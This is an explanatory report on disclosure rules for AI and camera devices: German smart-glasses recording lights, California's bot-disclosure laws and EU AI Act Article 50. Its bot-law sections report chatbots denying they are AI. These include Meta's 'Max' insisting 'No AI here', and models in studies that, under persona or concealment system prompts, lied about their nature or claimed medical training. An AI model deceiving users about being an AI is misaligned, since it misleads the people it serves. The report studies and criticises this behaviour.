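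The public might learn in time that glasses can contain cameras, as Schwenke thought it had with phones. But people usually have to hold up a phone to film with it, and others can see this. Someone who knows that glasses can contain cameras still doesn't know whether the pair across the train has one. Wang and colleagues found that people more familiar with smart glasses rated the LED as more adequate, but even current users rated it only around the middle of the scale.

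Some wearers like that people don't notice the glasses. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* quotes one who said "I really like how sneaky they are" and explained that their fiancée disliked being photographed with a phone but didn't notice the glasses. If a manufacturer made the light impossible to miss, this customer would lose part of what they paid for.

### The complaint, the lawsuit and the calls for a ban

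HateAid responded to the agency's decision by filing a criminal complaint in August 2026 with prosecutors at the cybercrime office in Frankfurt, according to its *Big Brother is watching* (2026). The complaint names the management of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban and Oakley, and four retailers: Fielmann, Apollo-Optik, Mister Spex and MediaMarkt. HateAid wants a landmark ruling, which would mean that a court, rather than the agency, decides how to interpret section 8.

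About 41 million people in Germany wear glasses, and HateAid's argument starts from its claim that Meta's are designed to be indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Section 8 is ambiguous on this point. The person affected must be able to recognise "the recording function", which could mean recognising that the glasses contain a camera, or only recognising when the camera is running. A light that comes on during recording can at best show that the camera is running. HateAid's demands address both readings. It wants the glasses to be clearly identifiable, for example through colour-coded cameras, and it wants protection against tampering.

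The first reading fits the ban's purpose better, since a person who knows that someone is wearing a camera can ask them to take it off before they film anything. But it would make the light nearly irrelevant, and the agency has told manufacturers for years that a light or sound can make a smart product legal. The retailers could also argue that they were not even negligent if they relied on the responsible regulator's public assessment.

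In its reply about tampering, Meta said that the second-generation camera switches off if something obscures the light, and that it was extending its safeguards, according to Brandsit's *Meta's smart glasses are raising concerns*. But the Hamburg investigators found that during video recording, the glasses check for a covered light only when recording starts. The safeguard also doesn't help when the light is uncovered but people can't see it in the sun.

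Nicolaus reports that politicians from three parties criticised the agency. Carolin Wagner of the Social Democrats called the light "absolutely inadequate" and wanted the agency to explain its assessment and review it. Jeanne Dillschneider of the Greens asked for clear criteria for manufacturers, such as an additional sound during filming. Donata Vogtschmidt of the Left Party wanted a general ban on smart glasses, arguing that the agency had paid too little attention to how much data the glasses process and how easily people could manipulate them.

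Wagner and Dillschneider preferred bans in sensitive places. Potsdam introduced one in June. In early September, Hamburg decided to ban smart glasses from swimming pools, saunas and public transport, with exceptions for people with impaired vision, but the ban had not taken effect by mid-September. Such a ban is a function rule limited to certain places, so it applies whether or not anybody can see a light. It doesn't entirely avoid the problem of disguise, though, because a pool attendant still has to tell camera glasses from ordinary ones, even when the camera is off and the light gives no clue.

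In October, European data protection authorities used their first guidelines on smart glasses to call for stronger marking of devices that film and record, according to Reuter (2026), in *Smartbrillen sind „hohes Risiko für Grundrechte und Freiheiten“*. Bitkom, the German technology industry's trade association, opposes a product ban and prefers public education and better product design, but it also accepts that people want a visible signal. Its *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026) cites a representative survey in which 43 percent of people had used smart glasses or would like to, 76 percent did not want other people to record them with such glasses, and 82 percent considered a clearly visible recording signal important.

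The dispute reached the civil courts in November, when the Federation of German Consumer Organisations announced that it had sued the Luxottica group company behind Ray-Ban, which makes and sells the glasses. Bergt (2026), in *Smart Glasses*, reported on 25 November that the federation was also planning to sue Meta, whereas iBusiness' *Smart Glasses* (2026) described proceedings against Meta as already under way. The Ray-Ban suit concerns notices in the company's online shop. Better notices there would help prospective buyers but do little for bystanders, who have no reason to visit the shop.

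### What the AI does with the picture

Vogtschmidt's complaint about data processing points to a problem that a brighter light would not fix. Suppose a wearer on a busy street asks the assistant which building is in front of them. The camera captures the street, including anyone walking past, and the AI works out an answer. On the second-generation glasses, the light stays off throughout, so a passer-by who knows what the light means and looks directly at it would conclude that the camera was not in use.

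Whether this counts as recording is disputed. Bitkom distinguishes devices that store images from those that only process them to perform a function, and stresses that having a camera is not the same as recording. The distinction makes some sense, because glasses that check for obstacles and discard each image at once intrude less than glasses that save video. But a company can also use it to justify leaving the light off, and bystanders can't tell which kind of processing is going on. Schwenke's example of a doll that sends only text would fall outside the German ban for a similar reason. In both cases, the law's idea of a recording doesn't cover everything an AI can learn from a camera or microphone.

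Even a light that came on for every AI question would tell bystanders very little. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about bodycams at a Swedish transport authority, that people must be given the essential facts when they are filmed, such as who is filming and why. The Hamburg authority applied this ruling to the glasses. According to PPC Land, it concluded that a wearer who relied on consent would have to make sure bystanders knew that Meta's AI might receive their data, and that Meta might use it to train its models if the wearer had left that setting on. A light can't convey these details, and few wearers are likely to explain them to every bystander.

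Bystanders are worst off when their data is used to train AI. Meta trains on Europeans' interactions with its AI unless they object. The wearer can opt out in the settings, but a passer-by has no relationship with Meta and probably doesn't know there is anything to object to. Meta offers bystanders a way to object, but the Hamburg authority found it much more cumbersome than the wearer's and said it did not apply to data already used. The authority concluded that Meta usually has no legal basis for training on bystanders' data.

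A court in Cologne had ruled in Meta's favour on AI training in May 2025, but that case was about public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The Hamburg authority argued that those users had chosen to make their posts public, had been informed and could opt out. The distinction seems fair, since the court relied on those facts and none of them applies to someone who walks past a pair of smart glasses.

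The authority did leave room for some valuable uses. A blind person may need the glasses to find their way or identify objects, and this interest can outweigh a bystander's in a particular case. A white cane or guide dog may also help others recognise the situation. The exception depends on what the person needs the AI for, which cannot be determined from the disguise or the light.

### Features that arrive after the sale

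The Hamburg investigators also looked inside the Meta AI app, which connects the glasses to a phone. Its storage contained empty database tables whose names referred to faces, groups of faces and uncertain matches between them. The investigators concluded that the structure for face recognition already existed, but they found no evidence that the glasses were identifying anybody.

An empty table is weak evidence of what a company intends, because developers leave unused structures in software for many reasons. PPC Land says that WIRED magazine and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported stronger evidence in June 2026. They found face-recognition software that a person could trigger manually to identify people the glasses had encountered before. Meta changed the software in late June, so others could no longer reproduce this. PPC Land's explanation is that the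 two findings concern different versions of the software, which would make them compatible.

Capabilities that can change after sale create a problem for a law that bans devices. When West Germany banned bugs in cigarette lighters, an inspector could open a lighter and see what it did, and it would do the same a year later. Meta can add a capability to its glasses long after someone buys them. The buyer might learn about the new feature from a notice in the app, but the people around the buyer would see the same frame and the same light.

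Adding face recognition to the glasses would make little difference under Section 8, which concerns whether people can recognise that a device records them. If the Bundesnetzagentur is right that the light is clear enough, it would remain clear enough after an update that let the wearer identify strangers by name. Yet being identified by a stranger is a much greater intrusion than being filmed by one. The GDPR does address this difference, because it prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies, whether or not anyone knows about the processing. The Hamburg authority said that both the wearer and Meta would have to meet these strict conditions if Meta switched the feature on.

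Updates can also remove a problem, as Meta's change in June did. The company could presumably use one to make the second-generation light come on during AI questions. Under the German ban, a product's legality can in principle change with such updates, since a product can become illegal years after its sale. But to rely on this, a regulator would have to retest the product after each important update, which can be hard. In the Hamburg investigation, the investigators could not read the glasses' memory chip, and encryption hid most of the app's communication with Meta's servers.

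## How do bot-disclosure laws work, and has California's made bots identify themselves?

People chatting online have no signal like the recording light on camera glasses. They see only messages, which a program can write as easily as a human can. In 2018 California became the first US state to pass a law against bots posing as people, Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001), which took effect on 1 July 2019.

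There is little sign that California's law has made bots identify themselves. It bans only a narrow kind of deception and assigns no one to enforce it, and no public prosecutor is known to have relied on it. Newer laws in California and other states cover more bots, and violations are easier to prove. But these laws still depend on somebody noticing that a bot has posed as a human, and people can no longer do that reliably.

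### What the 2018 law forbids

The ban is in California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*. A person breaks it only by doing all of the following:

1. using a bot to communicate with someone in California online
2. intending to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity
3. doing so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication
4. aiming, through that deception, to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election.

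An automated online account is a *bot* if all or substantially all of its actions or posts are not the result of a person. The lawyer Richard Schwartz pointed out in ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019) that nobody yet knew what "substantially all" meant. A customer-service account might not count as a bot if an employee takes over after a few automated questions. It is also unclear whether a post is "the result of a person" when a human writes the instructions and an AI model writes the post.

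The second and third conditions each require a separate intent. Schwartz's example is @chp_la, a Twitter account that automatically posted alerts about the California Highway Patrol's activity. If its operator removed every sign of automation and wanted people to think an officer was typing, the operator would still not break the law, because the alerts were not meant to sell anything or win votes. Because both conditions depend on what the operator intended, a breach is harder to prove than under the German and American bans on spy devices, which don't require an intent to deceive.

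The fourth condition limits the law to sales and votes. A bot account could argue about vaccines on a forum for months while claiming to be a nurse, and the law would not apply as long as the account sold nothing and was not trying to influence an election. The ban also applies only "online," which means on public websites and apps. AdExchanger's *California's Anti-Bot Law Raises the Stakes for the Use of AI Influencers* concludes that spam email is probably exempt because only the recipient sees it. An ordinary phone call from a bot would presumably be exempt too.

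Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers small websites. It defines an "online platform" as a public website or app with at least 10 million US visitors a month for most of the past year. Schwartz took this to mean that the law covers only bots on large social media platforms, not those on shops' own websites. *I Am Robot* (2019), by the law firm Perkins Coie, argues that the ban applies on any public website, and that the 10 million figure matters only for an exemption protecting web hosts and other companies that provide services to large platforms.

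The wording favours Perkins Coie's reading. The ban applies to communicating "online", and the definition of that word sets no minimum audience (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 410 (Wilson)*, 2025). On this reading the exemption doesn't achieve much, because a web host that merely carries somebody else's bot isn't using the bot and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. But the exemption does make clear that these companies don't have to search for bots.

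Finally, disclosure is a *safe harbour*, meaning that an operator who discloses that it is using a bot is not liable. The disclosure has to be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. Schwartz thought the word "bot" in the account's name or profile would probably be enough. The law is therefore a concealment rule with optional disclosure, and it doesn't require bots in general to identify themselves.

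### A shop assistant called Emma

Suppose an online shop sells running shoes through a chatbot named Emma, with a photo of a smiling young woman. The chatbot truthfully tells a customer that a shoe comes in her size, costs $90 and has a wide toe box. She buys the shoes and never learns that Emma is a program.

Emma is a bot, and on Perkins Coie's reading the shop's website counts as online. The name and photo are some evidence that the shop wanted customers to think Emma was human, and the shop wanted to sell shoes. But the shop must also have misled the customer about Emma's identity *in order to deceive her about the content of the communication*. Emma's messages about the shoes were accurate, so the shop probably isn't liable.

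A prosecutor could reply that a message also conveys who is speaking. That argument is stronger if Emma says it ran a marathon in the shoes, because that is a false claim about the evidence for the product. But if a human name alone were enough, the second layer of intent would add nothing to the first, and courts usually try to give every part of a statute some effect.

Some lawyers describe the law as much broader. Daily Journal's *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* reports that people have generally taken its commercial part to cover any customer-service bot. AdExchanger, by contrast, excludes bots that only help someone pay a bill or use a product, since they don't encourage a purchase. The two disagree about what counts as selling, but Emma is clearly selling, and even the broad reading still requires proof of deception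 about the content.

Cautious companies may label their chatbots anyway, because a label costs almost nothing and a lawsuit is expensive. The Assembly committee's analysis noted that Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama disclosed that they were AI before use, and it called openness the industry standard for language models and customer-service bots. But none of this shows that SB 1001 was the reason, because companies usually want people to know that the AI assistants they sell are AI.

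### Why the law is so narrow

The bill was a response to the 2016 US elections. According to Schwartz, the state Senate's analysis mentioned that Russian agents had published more than 131,000 messages on Twitter and reached 126 million Facebook users. The analysis also raised concerns about commercial tricks, such as fake reviews and bots that people bought in bulk to inflate their follower counts.

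Senator Robert Hertzberg's original bill was much broader, covering all bots, whatever their purpose, and requiring platforms to respond to reports about them. The EFF, the digital rights group that later examined Meta's glasses, lobbied for changes and called the result "a crucial victory". The EFF's account is therefore partisan, but it explains in detail what the legislature removed and why.

The first change limited the bill to sales and votes. The EFF argued that a rule for all bots would catch parodies and art projects and restrict their creators' speech. It also expected such a rule to lead to demands that account holders prove they were human, which would threaten online anonymity.

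The legislature also changed the definition of a bot. An earlier version covered accounts that were automated or designed to mimic a natural person's account. That would have included a parody account run by hand, but not automated posts from a fake organisation. The final version covers only automated accounts, so a paid troll who types every message is outside the law, even if the messages are just as deceptive as a bot's.

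The third change removed a takedown system. When a user reported a suspected bot, a platform would have had 72 hours to decide whether to label the account, delete it or leave it alone. The EFF objected that platforms can only guess whether an account is a bot from clues such as mouse movements, typing rhythm and internet addresses. A person who dictates text because of a disability might be mistaken for a bot. With so little time, a platform's easiest option would be to delete the account, and trolls could exploit this by reporting their opponents.

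These were good objections to the takedown system, but without it, the final law left the search for bots to users and prosecutors. Only the platforms were in a position to look for bots, because they can see how an account behaves across thousands of posts, while an ordinary user sees one conversation.

### Seven years without a known prosecution

SB 1001 doesn't state who can enforce it or what the penalty is. The law firm Perkins Coie wrote in 2019 that the state's attorney general could seek up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. Penalties could grow quickly if a court counted each conversation as a separate violation. But the legislature doesn't seem to have expected many cases. One of its committees estimated that the law would cost the state's justice department tens of thousands of dollars, which Schwartz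 calculated was less than the cost of one full-time lawyer for a year.

Searches find no case that a public prosecutor brought under the law, although they could miss a quiet settlement. *People v. Robots* (Stricke, 2020), a guide to enforcing the law, suggests that commercial cases have the best chance and that the law would benefit from a proper enforcement provision. It also addresses the more basic difficulty that a plaintiff may first need a subpoena to find out who runs an anonymous bot.

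Consumers have tried to use the law indirectly. SB 1001 gives them no express right to sue, and Schwartz doubted that a court would infer one. But the Unfair Competition Law lets people base a claim on a breach of another statute, so he thought deceived consumers might use it to sue over violations of the bot law. Perkins Coie's *Do You Have to Disclose When Your Users Are Interacting* (2024) describes a case in which customers of the weight-loss app Noom tried this, alleging that Noom had promised human coaches and supplied automated ones.

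This was a promising case for the bot law because the customers said they had paid for a human. But the *Nichols v Noom Settlement agreement* (2022) records that in August 2021 the court dismissed the part of their claim that relied on that law. Other claims survived, and the parties later reached a settlement valued at $56 million, so the settlement is poor evidence that the bot law works. However, one trial court's ruling does not prove that such a claim could never succeed.

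One reason for the lack of cases may be that prosecutors don't need this law. Because the law has a second intent requirement, a bot operator who breaks it has usually also committed ordinary fraud or false advertising. Schwartz wondered whether the law would do more than add another duty not to defraud.

A 2024 case against NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app, fits this explanation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Reaches Settlement with NGL Labs Over Children's Privacy* reports the allegation that users received automated messages that seemed to come from their contacts but came from the company. The FTC and Californian authorities relied on laws about deceptive advertising, unfair business practices, online subscriptions and children's privacy. Such messages are close to what SB 1001 was about, but the authorities could pursue the company without it.

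### The bill that would have replaced intent with a duty

In 2025 Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced AB 410, which would have repaired several of these weaknesses. The final text, in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), required anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously to make sure that it did three things:

- disclosed in its first communication with a person that it was a bot
- truthfully answered any later question about whether it was a bot or a human
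- did not try to mislead anyone about being a bot.

Under the bill, a prosecutor would not have had to prove intent, a sale or an attempt to win votes. Emma would have had to introduce itself as a bot even if everything it said about the shoes was true. The bill also named the officials who could sue, from the attorney general down to city prosecutors, set a penalty of $1,000 per violation, and removed the exemption for companies that serve large platforms.

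But its definition of a bot was narrower in one respect. It covered only accounts and applications that a reasonable person could take for a human and whose output came almost entirely from *generative AI*, meaning software that produces new text, images or sound. The law would no longer have covered a simple program that reposted the same political slogan from a thousand fake accounts, although such programs were among the reasons California passed SB 1001. The drafters were aiming at chatbots and seem to have neglected the older kind of bot.

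AB 410 had few open opponents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) listed Microsoft as a supporter and no opponents at that stage. Earlier, Oakland Privacy had objected to a draft definition that seemed to treat AI output as a person's work, and the EFF had again raised free-speech concerns. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 in June, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on 29 August, so the full Senate never voted on it.

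The record of that decision gives no reason. Cost is a possible reason. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) warned of unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts, where an eight-hour day costs about $10,500 in staff time. But the justice department expected no significant cost from this bill on its own.

### How later laws changed the trigger

Other laws depend on something easier to observe than the operator's intent. Perkins Coie's 2024 article explains that under Utah's law, as it took effect in May 2024, a business's generative AI must disclose that it is not human if a consumer asks. In occupations that need a licence or state certification, the business must disclose this without being asked. Fines are up to $2,500 per violation, and a company can't defend itself against a consumer-protection claim by blaming its bot.

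Utah's rule is easy to test because anyone can ask a bot whether it is one. It also suits games and role-play, since a user who wants the illusion can choose not to ask. But it protects only people who suspect they're talking to a bot, so it wouldn't have helped Emma's customer, who had no doubts and would never have asked.

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, uses a different test. Operators of *companion chatbots* have to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. National Law Review describes these chatbots as systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts customer-service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

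Like the German ban on disguised devices, the reasonable-person test depends on what the affected person can recognise. The conversations themselves are the main evidence, so a prosecutor doesn't need the company's internal emails. But the people most likely to be confused may not meet the legal standard of a reasonable person. If most adults know that a companion app is software, its operator could argue that it owes no notice to a lonely user who has come to believe otherwise.

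SB 243 is stricter about children, who get a reminder every three hours, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. It also changes who can go to court. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) calls it the first chatbot law to give injured consumers an express right to sue, whereas state authorities enforced the earlier ones. (California has since amended the section that contains the notice rule, as a list by the law firm Morrison Foerster records.)

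By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve require clear disclosure that the user is communicating with an AI. Some states require the notice at the start of a conversation, others require it to be repeated or to stay on the screen, and several are stricter for minors. Five of the laws apply to any bot that simulates human conversation, whether or not it keeps up a relationship with the user.

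Washington's law goes furthest. It will require providers to prevent companion chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, whereas several other states require this only for minors. With a disclosure requirement alone, a company could put a notice at the top of the screen and still let the chatbot claim to be human in the conversation below.

These laws mostly don't apply to Emma, because all of them except Hawaii's have exceptions for business bots. California filled part of that gap on 28 September 2026, when the governor signed AB 1609. The law (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026) bars companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer-service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, they must also give a clear disclosure in the medium the chatbot uses, so a phone bot must give it aloud. Only public prosecutors can enforce the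 law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. It will probably take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws passed this year.

AB 1609 also lets customers act on the disclosure. If a customer asks for a human during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. This is close to the choice that Walsh wanted callers to have. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) stated that chatbots were increasingly common "and everybody hates them", and cited a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81 percent of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately.

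The table shows what each law would mean for Emma, assuming that it runs on generative AI and sells shoes honestly.

| Law | What triggers the duty or ban | Must Emma disclose that it is a bot? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | Intent to deceive about both identity and content, for a sale or vote | Probably not |
| Utah, 2024 | A consumer's question | Only if a customer asks |
| California, SB 243 | A reasonable person would be misled by a companion chatbot | No, customer-service bots are exempt |
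| California, AB 410 (never passed) | The bot's first communication, and any later question | Yes |
| California, AB 1609 | A reasonable person is likely to be misled by a large company's chatbot | Yes at a large chain, no at a small shop |
| Washington, from 2027 | Use of a companion chatbot | Probably not, because of the business exception |

A small shop in California can therefore still give an honest sales bot a human name and photo. But if the bot falsely claims experience with the product, the shop could be breaking both SB 1001 and ordinary advertising law.

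### Who would notice a breach?

Bots raise the same problem as hidden cameras, because a customer who believes a shop's bot is a woman named Emma has no reason to report the shop. If a law relies on complaints, most of them will be about bots that imitate people badly.

Bots that imitate people well are now very hard to detect. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Southampton, reviews the evidence. It cites a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which language models passed the Turing test, and a study in which experienced academic reviewers struggled to tell abstracts written by ChatGPT from those written by humans. The Turing test experiment is more relevant to bot laws because people could question the models in live conversation, which reviewers can't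 do with an abstract. Companies have since built better models than the ones tested in that experiment.

People do no better with social media posts. The Assembly committee's analysis of AB 410 described a study of 1,000 participants in which most could not tell humans' posts from a bot's. The same researchers found they could easily create AI-driven accounts that platforms neither detected nor removed. The committee also quoted a 2022 estimate that between 25 and 68 percent of Twitter accounts were bots, a range too wide to show whether SB 1001 was reducing their number.

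Suspicion also does harm. Gausen and colleagues worry that people who can't tell humans from AI will become permanently wary and have to put more effort into every conversation. Some of them will presumably accuse real people of being bots, as the EFF feared platforms would.

Unlike the public, investigators can demand a company's records, interview its employees and read the instructions it gave its chatbot. In late 2025 California's attorney general announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). But investigators first need a reason to choose a particular company, and the easiest way to find one is to ask its chatbot whether it is human.

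### Asking the bot

In 2024, journalists at WIRED asked Max, a Meta chatbot modelled on the chef Roy Choi, whether it was an AI. The Senate committee's analysis of AB 410 quotes the conversation. Max replied that it was "the real deal" and that there was "No AI here", and it kept this up when the journalists pressed it. Yet Meta had placed a notice under the chatbot's name stating that AI generated the messages.

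Max's case shows how much depends on what triggers the duty to disclose. Under SB 1001, the notice would probably protect Meta, even if Max had been selling cookbooks. AB 410 would have made Max's denial a violation by requiring the bot to answer truthfully. Washington's law would also forbid the denial if Max counted as a companion chatbot. A user who sees both the notice and the denial has to decide which to believe, and the denial answers the user's question more directly.

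WIRED's examples were anecdotes, but Gausen and colleagues systematically tested six text models, two of them also by voice. They wrote 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", and combined them with 35 *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before a user arrives. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 trials per text model. GPT-4o, one of the six models, then graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Both false and evasive answers counted as failures.

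The instructions came in four kinds:

- With a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant, most models admitted to being AI almost every time. The exception was EVI, a model from the voice company Hume, which did so much less often.
- With a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50 percent for most of the text models.
- With an added instruction to stay in character, it fell further.
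- With an instruction never to say that it was an AI, every text model disclosed less than 1.5 percent of the time.

The second result matters most for companies that don't intend to deceive anyone. A business may give its chatbot a name and an age without deciding that the chatbot should lie, but in most of these tests such chatbots lied or dodged the question. SB 1001 handles this badly because it requires an intent to mislead, which the operator may never have had. A rule like Utah's fits better because it makes the business responsible for the chatbot's answer regardless of intent.

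The fourth result is useful to a prosecutor because an operator has to write down the instruction never to admit to being an AI. That written instruction is unusually clear evidence of intent to mislead people about the bot's identity. It would satisfy the first layer of SB 1001 but not the second.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave 16 openly available models the role of a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a classical musician or a small business owner, then asked about their expertise, for instance how they had acquired their knowledge. He counted any acknowledgement of being an AI. Without a professional role, the models acknowledged it in at least 99.8 percent of answers. With one, the average fell to 36.2 percent. The rate was lowest for the neurosurgeon role, at 24 percent, and some models claimed to have attended medical school and a surgical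 residency.

Diep never had the models asked "Are you an AI?", so his figures don't show how often they would have broken Utah's answer-if-asked rule. His prompts also assigned the models a human career, which strongly encouraged them to make up a history for it. The figures are better evidence of what happens when users don't ask directly. A patient is more likely to ask a doctor where she trained than whether she is human, and a rule that applies only when users ask whether they're talking to an AI wouldn't cover a false answer about training.

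A company can make its chatbot more honest about being an AI by adding one line to its instructions, but another line telling it to hide this can largely cancel the effect. Diep added a sentence to the neurosurgeon prompt telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature. This raised disclosure from 22.7 to 66.6 percent, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2 percent. When Gausen and colleagues placed a sentence like Diep's specific one before instructions that told models to hide what they were, disclosure stayed below 25 percent.

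Gausen and colleagues conclude that developers should train models to admit to being AI whenever a user directly asks, whatever role they are playing. A chatbot could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that is a role, but not to "Are you a human?". Businesses that build products on such a model could not simply leave out this behaviour, as they could a label. This was still a proposal, since a single sentence was enough to switch the behaviour off in their tests. Anyone can also retrain an openly available model to remove it.

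These percentages are probably out of date. The models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and companies have since replaced most of the others. The tests were also in English and, in Gausen and colleagues' case, used a single question with no earlier conversation. But the tests are cheap to run, and the researchers published their code. A regulator could ask every popular companion app the same 20 questions each month to see which claim to be human, much as customs agents once bought bugs from Spy Shops.

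This would work for products that a regulator can open and question. It would not find an anonymous account on a forum or a scammer on the phone, where the operator has a strong incentive to write the fourth kind of instruction. Gausen and colleagues mention kidnapping scams in which criminals clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. A parent who gets such a call is unlikely to ask whether the voice is AI-generated.

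## What must be disclosed under the EU AI Act, and do systems comply?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that supply chatbots in Europe to build them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them. This also protects people who never suspect a bot, unlike Utah's rule that a chatbot's identity must be disclosed if someone asks. The article also covers AI-generated content, deepfakes and systems that read people's emotions.

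It is too early to tell how well companies comply. The main audit of AI image generators dates from 2025, before the duties applied, and found that a minority marked their images adequately. A larger audit from September 2026 tested social media platforms, which mostly have no duties under Article 50. Both audits suggest that the marks are the weakest part of the scheme.

### Who owes what to whom

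The Act divides the duties between *providers* and *deployers*. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a company that makes an image generator is a provider, and a news site that illustrates its articles with that generator is a deployer. A company that builds a system for its own use can be both.

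| Duty | Who owes it | What people must be able to learn | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Provider | That they are interacting with an AI system | The fact is obvious, or the law authorises the system for fighting crime |
| Article 50(2) | Provider | That AI generated or altered an image, video, recording or text, if they check it with software | Standard editing, insubstantial changes, authorised crime-fighting |
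| Article 50(3) | Deployer | That a system is reading their emotions or sorting them into groups by their biometric data | Crime-fighting that the law permits |
| Article 50(4) | Deployer | That a deepfake, or a text informing the public on a matter of public interest, comes from AI | Authorised crime-fighting; for text, human review with editorial responsibility; a lighter rule for art and satire |

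The Act covers this only briefly, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, give the detail. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, the disclosure must be clear and come no later than a person's first encounter with the system or the content. A line in the terms of use doesn't count, because people rarely read them.

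### Telling people they are talking to an AI

Article 50(1) applies to a product that meets four criteria:

1. It is an AI system, which rules out a simple out-of-office reply.
2. Its provider intends it to interact with people, so that information or actions pass in both directions. A spam filter doesn't do this.
3. The interaction is direct. If an employee uses AI to draft an answer, then properly reviews it and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee.
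4. The system interacts with a human being and not only with other machines.

A company can't avoid the third criterion just by allowing an employee to step in. California's 2018 law is much vaguer about services that combine AI and human staff.

Emma, the chatbot that sells running shoes, meets all four criteria. It would have to identify itself even on a small shop's website, and even if everything it said about the shoes was true. A European regulator can check for the notice by opening the chat, whereas a prosecutor under California's 2018 law has to prove an intent to deceive.

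The two laws also bind different companies, since California's applies to whoever uses the bot and Article 50(1) applies to whoever provides it. Under the EU rule, a software firm that sells the same chatbot to a thousand shops is responsible for building in the notice, whoever its customers are. If a shop retrains the chatbot and runs it under its own name, the shop becomes the provider of a new system. It is less clear whether a shop becomes a provider merely by giving the chatbot a human name and a life story.

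A plain sentence at the start of the chat, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", would be enough to disclose that the chatbot Emma is an AI. The European Commission considers "your shopping assistant" ambiguous, presumably because humans also work as shopping assistants. It also rejects a general statement that services on a website use AI, since the customer still wouldn't know whether Emma was one of them. It rejects "this system uses LLMs" because the statement names a technology (large language models) without telling the customer that no human is answering.

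One prominent notice is usually enough, but the guidelines call for reminders from AI companions and from systems that give financial or health advice. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems likely to be confused. Many of the chatbots with human personas that Gausen and colleagues tested would have failed this requirement.

#### When the AI is obvious

A provider doesn't have to give notice if the AI would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The phrase comes from EU consumer law, where it describes the average consumer. The European Commission expects a provider to work out who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target market, and consider what an average member of that group would notice. The exemption covers code-review tools that only professional developers can use, and computer-controlled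 characters in a single-player video game if their nature is clear to everyone who plays. It doesn't cover a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

The European guidelines lower the standard when children, elderly people or people with disabilities are likely to be in the audience, whereas the reasonable-person test in California's companion chatbot law may not protect a lonely user who is more easily misled than most. For systems open to the general public, the guidelines rule out the exception if the AI would be less obvious to such users, so it will rarely apply to consumer products. A company could argue in court that the Commission has replaced the well-informed person in the Act with a much more vulnerable one.

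The Act also makes an exception for law enforcement. For example, police can use an undercover AI agent to investigate suspects online if the law authorises this and protects other people's rights. The exception doesn't cover a police chatbot that lets the public report crimes.

#### Whom an agent acts for

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose more than chatbots do. Under the guidelines, an agent must identify itself as an AI and name the person it is acting for. If Anna's agent phones a restaurant to book a table, it should tell the employee that it is an AI calling for Anna. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact, so they must design it to disclose these facts whenever the agent is reasonably likely to be dealing with a human.

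The duty to name the person behind an AI agent comes close to Pasquale's proposal that AI systems should indicate who controls them. It is useful because a restaurant that receives fifty false bookings needs to know who is responsible more than it needs to know that software made the calls. But Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The duty to name the person is the Commission's interpretation, and a court might not accept it.

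### Telling people what the AI does

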